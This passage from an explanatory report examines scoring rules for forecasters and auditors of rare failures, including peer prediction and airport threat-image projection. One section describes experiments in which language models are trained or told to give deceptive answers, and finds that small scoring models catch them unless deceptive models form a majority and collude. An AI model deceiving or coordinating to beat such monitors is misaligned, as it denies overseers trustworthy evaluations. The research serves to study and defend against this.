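plus the cost of the effort. Here θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for agreement (not the base rate). Each forecaster does best to report what their own research suggests. But the model assumes that they begin with no opinion at all.

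Now suppose that there is an orthodox estimate that everyone knows. Let w be the weight that an honest forecaster would give to their own research instead of the orthodox estimate, and let r be π/(α + π), the share of the incentive that comes from agreement. If the evidence is normally distributed, the model's equilibrium weight on one's own research becomes

$$\frac{(1-r)\,w}{1-rw}.$$

If the research is as reliable as the orthodox estimate, w is one half. It falls to 1/11 when agreement counts nine times as much as truth, and to zero when only agreement counts. Karger and colleagues suggest larger prizes to encourage effort, but these would also strengthen the incentive to stay close to the orthodox estimate.

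In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted US Covid deaths with and without various policies, under reciprocal scoring. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Four of the 19 had thought the other team might be biased, and three had thought they had information the other team lacked. The distortion was modest, but these forecasters had been chosen partly for their integrity.

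The study also shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of 13 policies and policy bundles by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast for total US Covid deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September, the actual number had reached nearly 317,000. Both teams drew on published epidemiological models and news stories, so they could easily make the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring rewarded them for agreeing even when both were wrong.

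In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This does not necessarily support the lower numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. People who assume that others think as they do will score badly whenever their own view is far from the median, even if they are right. If most forecasters share auditor B's low estimate, reciprocal scoring will tend to rank B above auditor A, even though A is right.

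### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

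| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. That would be more than enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the experts' favour if these were four independent yes-or-no events. But they are closer to a single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, much as one tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima. Using the score that AI actually reached as the threshold also favours whoever expected more progress.

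The experts also expected more progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, but here their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was 3.50 dollars per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' 4.50 and an actual cost of 7.50. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

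The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen. An algorithm that always predicts no change has the same advantage as auditor B on a record with no failures. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

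The organisers had hoped to use participants' accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose views of extinction to trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Nearer questions as stand-ins

Despite this result, skill at short-run forecasting may still be useful for judging extinction risk. With only 38 questions and forecasters of similar skill, luck accounts for much of anyone's score, which would hide a weak relationship between short-run accuracy and extinction forecasts. But for now a client cannot use these records to choose between a forecaster who says 6% and one who says 1%.

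A longer record will help only if it includes questions on which the two sides disagree. The XPT participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two forecasters give an event the same probability, they get the same score whatever happens. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues therefore look for early warning signs that are closely related to the distant outcome but not to one another, so that each adds new information.

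Such signs are hard to find when views are far apart. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A single event can be that persuasive only if the sceptic thinks it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of happening when no catastrophe is coming, so it must be an event the sceptic does not expect to see.

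The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Even a yes would mainly support the experts' view of how fast AI is advancing. The chance of such an AI causing extinction would still be a matter of judgement, just as the last steps from a nuclear near miss to a meltdown have to be estimated with a model.

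### Nobody collects a bet on extinction

If organisers did pay for forecasts of extinction by outcome, even a proper scoring rule would reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster who believes the probability is p states q, and receives one dollar minus the Brier score in 2100. After extinction the payment is worthless, so the expected useful payment is

$$(1-p)(1-q^2).$$

The expected score is highest when the forecaster reports an extinction probability of q = 0, whatever they believe. With an ordinary rare failure, auditor B risks a large penalty for understating the danger, but nobody can impose one after extinction. Astral Codex Ten asks whether superforecasters, who are used to markets and tournaments, might therefore lean towards low numbers, and whether experts might instead be protecting their reputations. Reciprocal scoring avoids the problem of unenforceable penalties because it pays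 forecasters without waiting to see whether extinction occurs.

Another way around this problem is for the sceptic to pay first. A sceptic who believes the risk is 1% could give a worried forecaster one dollar now, to be repaid with a premium if humanity survives. The sceptic would need at least 1.01 dollars back, and a forecaster who believes the risk is 6% would agree to repay up to 1.06. Ignoring interest, both would expect to gain from a repayment between those amounts. But interest of just 1% a year from 2022 to 2100 would more than double the dollar, so the terms of the bet would depend far more on how much each person needs cash than on their beliefs about the risk.

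On ordinary questions, delay can also push forecasts upwards. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a leading forecaster who expected many points if an event happened soon, and doubted that they would still care about the score if it took five years to resolve the other way. The scoring on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, had a similar flaw. It averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the whole time that a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year. The forecast for those two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. The best opening forecast is then

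$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 2/52} \approx 74\%.$$

### When only the winner gets paid

Tournaments usually give prizes to the top few, which tempts contestants to misreport, as it tempted auditor A to understate a risk. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes is 20% likely. By reporting anything above 90%, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, and so would expect an 80% chance of winning.

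Some contestants do choose their forecasts to win prizes. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results described modelling what competitors would submit and searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of about 30 players and five questions, and gave one player the exact probabilities. That player finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time when honest, and 17.3% after distorting the forecasts on two questions. With about ten questions, most of the advantage from distorting a single forecast was gone. But when failures are rare, even thousands of audits may include only one or two that separate the contestants. The experiment on reciprocal scoring also gave forecasters a reason to distort their answers, since only the top five in each of the two scored groups won money.

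The lottery that Witkowski and colleagues propose as a remedy works as follows. For n forecasters and one event, let $R_i$ be one minus forecaster i's Brier score, and let $\bar R_{-i}$ be the average of the same quantity for everyone else. Forecaster i wins the prize with probability

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \bar R_{-i}\right).$$

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. Forecasters cannot influence each other's scores, so they can improve their chance of winning only by improving their own expected score. Under the Brier score, the best way to do that is to report what they believe. In the example, a forecaster who believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 80%, and 49.4% by reporting 95%. If the chances were simply proportional to the scores, honesty would no longer be the best strategy, because the total of the scores would depend on the outcome.

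With many independent events, the organiser can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If forecasters also believe the events are independent, they still do best by reporting honestly, and the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. When failures are rare, that chance grows extremely slowly. Auditor A's advantage over auditor B in each lottery is so small that A would need roughly 2.5 trillion deployments to have a 90% chance of winning the prize.

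## Peer prediction: scoring auditors against one another

The reciprocal scoring used in the extinction tournament is one form of peer prediction. Most other forms simply ask each auditor what they found. They suit a client who wants to know which systems have a flaw but cannot check the answers. If two auditors genuinely inspect the same systems separately, their reports should agree more often than by chance, because the same flaws influence both.

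Take two auditors, C and D, who check a series of systems for a flaw that 1% of them have. Each auditor flags 80% of the flawed systems and 5% of the sound ones, so the hit rate h is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate f is 0.05. If their errors are independent, their verdicts combine as follows:

| | D flags | D passes |
|---|---|---|
| C flags | 0.89% | 4.86% |
| C passes | 4.86% | 89.39% |

Paying C whenever the two verdicts match would discourage honest reporting. Honest verdicts match 90.3% of the time, but C would match D 94.3% of the time by passing every system without looking. Even when C has found an apparent flaw, the chance that D will flag the same system is only 15%, because most of C's flags are false alarms, so C is more likely to be paid if it passes the system.

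### Scoring a forecast of the other auditor's verdict

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved this problem by turning C's verdict into a forecast of D's. C reports only its verdict, and the client calculates the chance that D flags the system, which is 15.4% if C flags it and 5.2% if C passes it. The client then grades that forecast against D's actual verdict with a proper scoring rule and pays C the score.

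Suppose that D is honest and C has found an apparent flaw. Under the logarithmic rule, C expects −0.43 nats from flagging the system and −0.50 from passing it, so C does better by reporting honestly, even though D will probably disagree. Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning each auditor expects a strictly lower score from lying if the others are honest. The client can also scale up the scores to make inspection worth the effort.

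The client needs the base rate and both error rates to calculate the forecasts, and the auditors must believe the same numbers. If the client is wrong about the base rate, an auditor can score higher by lying. Suppose the client thinks that 1 system in 1,000 is flawed, while the auditors know that it is 1 in 20. The client then forecasts a 6.2% chance that the other auditor will flag the system if the first flags it, and a 5.0% chance if the first passes it. An auditor who has found nothing puts that chance at 5.8%. This is closer to 6.2%, so the auditor does better by flagging the system.

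Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but C and D passing every system is another, because neither gains by being the only one to flag something. In the original example, each auditor then scores −0.05 nats per system, which is better than the average of −0.22 when both are honest.

### Bayesian truth serum

A client who uses Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't need to know the base rate or the error rates. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

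$$\ln \frac{\text{share of respondents who gave the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}},$$

and a second score rewards accurate predictions. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it.

Suppose a large panel of auditors like C and D inspects one system. An auditor who finds an apparent flaw expects more flags than auditors who find nothing do, and so thinks the panel will underestimate the number of flags. That auditor expects a score of 0.19 for flagging the system and −0.20 for passing it, even though they expect about 85% of the panel to pass it. An auditor who finds nothing expects −0.08 for flagging and about zero for passing.

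Prelec proved that honesty is a strict equilibrium here too, when respondents start with the same beliefs about how common the answers are. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers have applied the method to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. It suits safety audits less well because the original proof requires many respondents, and few clients can afford a large panel for every system. Auditors may also start with very different beliefs, as A and B would if they disagreed about flaws as much as they do about failures.

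### Same case minus different cases

When two auditors, C and D, judge many systems, the client can compare their records instead of asking for predictions. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this approach in 2013 for yes-or-no answers, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it in 2016 to questions with more than two possible answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes the extended version. In it, C gains a point if C and D agree on a system, and loses a point if C's verdict on that system matches D's verdict on a different, randomly chosen system.

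An auditor who passes everything agrees with D as often when they judge different systems as when they judge the same one, so their average score is zero. Always saying "safe" is still an equilibrium, but it no longer scores higher than honest reporting. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no combination of strategies scores higher than honest reporting, and that strategies which ignore the evidence score strictly lower.

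For yes-or-no verdicts, the client only needs to know that honest auditors agree more often than chance. For scales with more than two answers, the client must know or estimate which pairs of answers tend to occur together. The proofs also assume that the systems are independent draws from the same population and that each auditor treats them all alike.

### The reward for inspecting when flaws are rare

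C's expected payment for honest work is twice the covariance of the two auditors' flags, which is the chance that both flag the same system minus the chance that they would do so if their verdicts were unrelated. With independent errors, both auditors flag a flawed system with probability h² and a sound one with probability f². The covariance is therefore

$$\pi h^2 + (1-\pi) f^2 - \big(\pi h + (1-\pi) f\big)^2 = \pi(1-\pi)(h-f)^2.$$

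The factor π(1 − π) is largest when half of the systems are flawed and shrinks almost in proportion to π when flaws are rare. The last column of the table shows how much a point must be worth for an honest auditor to recover the cost of an inspection, if each one costs 1,000 dollars:

| Base rate | Covariance | Expected points per system | Dollars per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.141 | 0.281 | 3,600 |
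| 1% | 0.0056 | 0.011 | 90,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.00056 | 0.0011 | 890,000 |

Hiring better auditors hardly helps, because even two perfect ones (h = 1, f = 0) would have a covariance of only 0.001 at a base rate of 0.1%.

The stakes in the last row are also too high to be practical. At a base rate of 0.1%, an honest auditor gains a point on 4.87% of systems and loses one on 4.76%. To pay an average of $1,000 per system, the client would therefore have to pay or fine the auditor $890,000 on about one system in ten. The client can reduce this noise by comparing each verdict with D's verdicts on many other systems instead of one, but the gap in expected score between honest work and no work stays just as small. At that base rate, about four in five of the systems that both auditors flag are sound.

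### How many systems the auditors must share

The methods of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues work with only two shared systems if their assumptions hold. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) ask what is needed without such assumptions. They require that unrelated verdicts earn zero on average, and that auditors can never raise their expected pay by distorting their findings, whatever the base rate and error rates.

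With a fixed number of three or fewer shared systems, they prove, only a payment that always averages zero meets both conditions. With four or five systems and yes-or-no verdicts, there is exactly one useful payment rule, apart from changes of scale. It is the determinant mutual information proposed by Yuqing Kong, whose expected payment is 16 times the square of the covariance. For four systems, the steadiest version of the rule is short:

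| Verdicts on the four systems | Payment |
|---|---|
| Both auditors flag two and both pass the other two | 8/3 |
| C flags exactly the two that D passes | 8/3 |
| Each of the four combinations of verdicts occurs once | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Perfect disagreement is rewarded in the second row because it is as informative as perfect agreement. A client who knew that D always said the opposite of C could work out either auditor's verdicts from the other's.

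Squaring the covariance makes the rare-flaw problem much worse. The average payment is 0.32 at a base rate of 50%, but 0.0005 at 1% and 0.000005 at 0.1%. At 1%, two honest auditors who share four systems receive nothing 99.9% of the time. Otherwise, they get the penalty slightly more often than the reward.

A longer record makes the payment steadier. One modest standard is that the payment's standard deviation should be no larger than its average. By Aznag and colleagues' variance formula, C and D would need to share about 12 systems to meet this standard at a base rate of 50%, about 1,000 at 1% and about 39,000 at 0.1%. The number of flawed systems in these records also rises, from about 6 to 10 to 39, because coincidental false alarms increasingly obscure the real flaws.

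*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to longer scales. If both auditors choose among n answers, they need at least 2n shared systems, so a five-level risk rating requires at least ten. If one auditor uses five levels and the other only passes or fails systems, no fixed number of shared systems is enough, and the auditor with five levels earns zero on average under any rule that meets the conditions.

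A client needs only three shared systems on average if it lets the number vary, but this can create new ways to cheat. In one design by Aznag and colleagues, the client sometimes keeps asking for verdicts until the auditor repeats an earlier one, and pays more the longer this takes. An auditor can therefore raise the payment by not repeating that verdict.

### Rankings and bonuses

Asking auditors to rank items is one way to avoid the problem of rare flags. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay auditors for each pair of items they order the same way as a peer. An auditor who expects a peer to pass nearly everything can safely do the same, but has no such safe answer when asked which of two items is worse. The paper proves that honest ranking is the best response to an honest peer under two main conditions. The items must be interchangeable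 before anyone inspects them, and an honest auditor's view of any pair must be more likely to match a peer's than to contradict it.

Comparing auditors' rankings works best when risk varies gradually across systems. If 1 system in 1,000 has a serious flaw and the rest are sound, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs include the flawed one, so 99.8% of the payment depends on how the auditors order sound systems. Rankings also don't measure the level of risk, so two auditors could rank a hundred systems identically even if their risk estimates for each one differed tenfold.

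Most of these methods guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score, which isn't enough if auditors care about something else, such as a bonus for passing a threshold. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, stochastically dominant truthfulness, under which honesty gives an auditor at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy does. They found that no existing method has this property without strong assumptions. One method, for example, gives more points for agreement on rarer answers. With the 1% base rate used earlier, a matching flag would earn 17 points and a matching pass about 1. An auditor who needed 17 points on a system to earn a bonus would flag everything, which raises the chance of the bonus from 0.9% to 5.8% but lowers the average score. A simple fix is to turn the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize,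 but this adds a lot of noise. For yes-or-no answers, Zhang and colleagues propose a less noisy method that fixes in advance how many flags each auditor's record will contain. The client changes randomly chosen verdicts to reach that number and then scores auditors on plain agreement, so passing everything no longer helps. Chen and colleagues prove that their ranking method also has the stronger property.

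### Agreement without inspection

The covariance measures whether two auditors respond to the same thing, even if that thing isn't the flaw. Suppose C and D secretly agree to flag every system with an odd serial number. Their verdicts always match and half of them are flags, so the covariance is 0.25 and each earns half a point per system. Without doing any work, they each earn 45 times what honest auditors earn at a base rate of 1%.

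The client can make such deals harder by hiding serial numbers, shuffling the systems, and drawing each auditor's partner at random from a large pool. The strongest guarantee from Chen and colleagues similarly holds only if auditors cannot coordinate on how the items are numbered.

Even when labels are hidden, auditors can still rely on easily observed features of the systems. If some developers have a bad reputation, C and D could both flag those developers' systems without inspecting them. They wouldn't need to conspire, because each could guess that the other would take the same shortcut. A client who suspects this can draw the second, comparison system from the same developer as the first. Agreement based only on the developer's name then appears equally often in both comparisons and cancels out. But this works only for shortcuts that the client has thought of.

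Honest auditors with the same training present a harder problem, because they may make the same mistakes. At a base rate of 1%, if C and D miss the same fifth of the flawed systems instead of each missing a fifth independently, their pay rises by 29% even though they are no more accurate. If instead they raise false alarms about the same 5% of sound systems, their pay rises more than ninefold. A perfect auditor paired with C would then earn a seventh of what D earns, because D shares C's false alarms.

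Pairing auditors with different backgrounds should reduce agreement that comes from shared training, but without any ground truth the client still can't tell whether two auditors agree for that reason or because they are right. Checking even a small sample of their verdicts against the truth would help the client tell the difference.

### Experiments on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on AI models, where the client's problem is that the model being judged may be more capable than the judge. Several language models answer the same question. A separate and usually much smaller model then estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. If $A_s$ is the answer under evaluation and $A_t$ is the answer to be predicted, the score is

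$$\ln \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln \Pr(A_t).$$

An answer earns a high score if it helps the small model predict the other models' answers. Qiu and colleagues add up the scores over all pairs of answers. If all the models share prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. They also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, if the pool is large and its members are representative of the same population.

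The tests used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to check the results. In the first experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgments of a model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

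The second experiment tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. The researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. When the models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, asking the judge directly was worse than guessing. Peer prediction worked best when the size gap was large, including when the models were more than 100 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't work out the answer alone and so relies heavily on the answer it sees, which helps it a lot if the answer is honest and harms it a lot if the answer is deceptive.

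The pattern is less consistent across individual pairs of models. A scoring model with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy of a model 20 times its size the higher score on 79% of questions. When scoring the same model, one with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44% of questions, which is worse than chance, and one with 7 billion did so on 74%.

Scoring models that were too capable also did badly at recognising correct answers. The table shows the correlation between the scores and whether an answer was correct, for models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

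| Parameters of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no result tend to be low, so their signs matter more than their sizes. With the largest scoring model, wrong answers tended to get higher peer-prediction scores than right ones. A client would therefore have to choose the scoring model carefully, and Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

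To check whether the method simply rewards whatever most models say, the researchers used models from three families, with as many deceptive models as honest ones, and found a similar advantage for weak scoring models. They found it again with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. The results are encouraging, but they don't rule out blind spots that all the families share. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare flaws, because deceptive answers were common in all of them.

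The results were worse when deceptive models made up at least half of a group of four and the scoring model was nearly as large as they were. With one deceptive model in the group, the honest ones scored higher, but with two or three, the deceptive ones did. A scoring model with 360 million parameters still gave honest models higher scores when two of the four were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues don't claim to have solved collusion, and their proofs cover only models that deceive independently.

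## Airport X-ray screening: planting fake threats among real bags

A client who cannot check auditors' verdicts on real flaws can plant some flaws and see whether the auditors find them. Airports have done this for more than 20 years. Their screeners look at X-ray images of bags, hardly any of which contain a bomb or a gun. If a screener misses a weapon, the airport will probably never know, so it cannot calculate the share of real weapons that its screeners find.

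### How the machine plants a threat

Threat image projection (TIP) software solves this problem by occasionally inserting a stored X-ray image of a weapon at a random position in the image of a passenger's cabin bag. A screener who notices the weapon presses a button and immediately gets a message that it was fake. A screener who doesn't react in time gets a message that they missed one (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). If the screener presses the button when the software has planted nothing, staff inspect the bag.

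A screener's hit rate is the share of planted weapons they find. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) reports that European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and that some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their results.

Planting also makes threats common enough to count. If 1 bag in 100,000 contained a real weapon, a screener would have to inspect about 10 million bags to see 100. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the machines planted fake weapons in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would see 100 in about 3,400 bags.

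The false-alarm rate is harder to measure. Screeners also reject bags because of large bottles or electronics that passengers should have taken out, and the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejections. That total also includes any real guns that screeners find, because the software didn't plant them.

### Rare threats are easier to miss

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The usual formulas hold an auditor's hit rate constant however rare the flaws are, so they don't account for this effect.

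Experiments with X-ray images of bags gave similar results. In an example from a talk by Wolfe, reported by WBUR (2011), a typical searcher misses about four weapons when 20 of 40 bags contain them, but eight or nine when the same 20 bags are mixed into a pile of 1,000. Training doesn't prevent the effect. In 2013 Wolfe and other colleagues published tests of newly trained US airport screeners, who also missed more threats when threats were rare.

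Planting common threats does not necessarily help people find rare ones. In another experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, half of the images contained a target, but one type of target appeared in only 1% of images, and observers missed 52% of those.

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied even rarer items with data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search virtual luggage. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that the data covered 20 million searches. Detection rates fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time an item became ten times rarer, and this logarithmic relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. The researchers have since replicated the effect several times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.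 The players were not professional screeners and had little practice at recognising the rarest items, so they may have missed these items partly because they didn't know what to look for, a problem shared by auditors looking for exotic flaws.

### Ability and caution

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people needed more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while the ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%.

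This is a problem for anyone who ranks screeners by hit rate, because the hit rate depends on caution as well as ability. The standard measure of ability is

$$d' = z(h) - z(f),$$

where h and f are the hit and false-alarm rates, as before, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1). Take two screeners with a d′ of 2. One flags 16% of harmless bags and catches 84% of weapons. The other flags only 2.3% of harmless bags and catches 50% of weapons. They are equally good at telling weapons from harmless objects, but a ranking by hit rate would put the first far ahead.

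Hofer and Schwaninger followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months and found that individual screeners flagged from 0% to 19% of the bags in which the software had planted no fake threat. A screener paid only for detecting threats would earn the most by flagging every bag.

Caruso and colleagues also found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every image whether they had been right. They suggest this happens because most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. TIP largely avoids this problem because screeners get no message when they correctly pass an ordinary bag.

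### Planted threats help only with similar threats

Planted threats measure screeners' hit rates, and they might also make screeners better at finding real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea on students. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, students found more of the Ts in the original 250.

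In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. The more of the extra displays contained a letter, the more students improved at finding it.

The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. One letter appeared in 80% of the extra displays and the other in 20%. The overall hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. The students looked first at items that resembled the more common letter, but they did not inspect more items before giving up. A fourth experiment suggested that the extra displays helped because they made targets seem more common, and that feedback alone was not enough.

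False alarms did not increase in these experiments, which Becker and colleagues take as evidence that the students searched better and were not just readier to report a target. But the false alarm rate was usually only around 1%, so a small increase would have been hard to detect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Planting is not always the best remedy. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases in a simulated screening task did not improve detection over having two people check each image.

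An airport that plants mostly images of guns can therefore expect its screeners to get better at finding guns, and their hit rates may be a poor guide to how well they find anything else. The same could happen to auditors who are tested on flaws planted in AI models. At the European airport, more than half of the stored pictures showed bombs, which is sensible if a missed bomb would do the most harm.

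### How many planted threats it takes to rank two people

Suppose that one screener finds 80% of planted weapons in the long run and another finds 60%. The airport wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5% significance level. Each screener must then see about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[h_1(1-h_1)+h_2(1-h_2)\big]}{(h_1-h_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.40}{0.04} \approx 80$$

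planted weapons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. The last column of the table uses the European airport's average of 345 planted weapons per screener every six months:

| Hit rates to tell apart | Planted weapons per screener | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 6 weeks |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 5 months |
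| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 19 months |

The formula does not include the frequency of real weapons, because the airport decides how many fake ones to plant. An airport can therefore compare two screeners within weeks, whereas distinguishing auditors A and B took thousands of audits because failures were rare.

Ranking a whole workforce requires reliable scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, as opposed to luck. Buser and colleagues estimated it from about 1.2 million planted weapons shown to 728 screeners over four years. They randomly divided each screener's results into two halves and checked how closely the two hit rates agreed across screeners. Reliability rose with the number of planted weapons as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

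$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

In the first six months of the study, 93 planted weapons gave a reliability of 0.7. By the Spearman-Brown formula, twice as many would give 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82.

If scores and errors are normally distributed, scores with a reliability of 0.7 rank two randomly chosen screeners correctly about 82% of the time, and scores with a reliability of 0.9 do so about 90% of the time. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 acceptable as a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score means compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 would have taken 214 planted weapons per screener, on average over the study.

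The scores became less reliable over the four years. By the last six months, a screener had to see 189 planted weapons for a reliability of 0.7 and 728 for 0.9, and nobody saw that many. The average hit rate had risen above 90%, so most scores were close to the maximum and could differ little between screeners. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

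The choice of fake threat pictures can matter more than their number. Hofer and Schwaninger compared each cabin baggage screener's hit rates on odd and even days. Even with seven months of data, the correlation was only 0.33. The standard picture library was so easy that nearly everyone scored close to the maximum. For 74 screeners of checked baggage, who worked with harder pictures, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

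The checked-baggage system also inserted complete images of bags, made by combining each of 64 bombs with eight bags. At a cabin checkpoint, the software inserts only the weapon, so one screener may get a knife hidden behind a laptop while another gets the same knife in plain view. Complete images remove much of this variation in difficulty. The system can also show the same bags without a bomb, which gives a proper false-alarm rate. Cabin screeners would notice a complete fake image, because they can see the passengers and their bags.

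To score individual screeners, Hofer and Schwaninger recommend a large library of representative threat pictures of varying difficulty, and suggest that airports consider removing the easiest and hardest ones.

### Covert tests

High scores on planted pictures are useful only if they predict how well screeners find real objects. Airports check this with covert tests, in which testers pose as passengers and try to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. These tests can also cover hand searches and pat-downs, which threat image projection (TIP) cannot.

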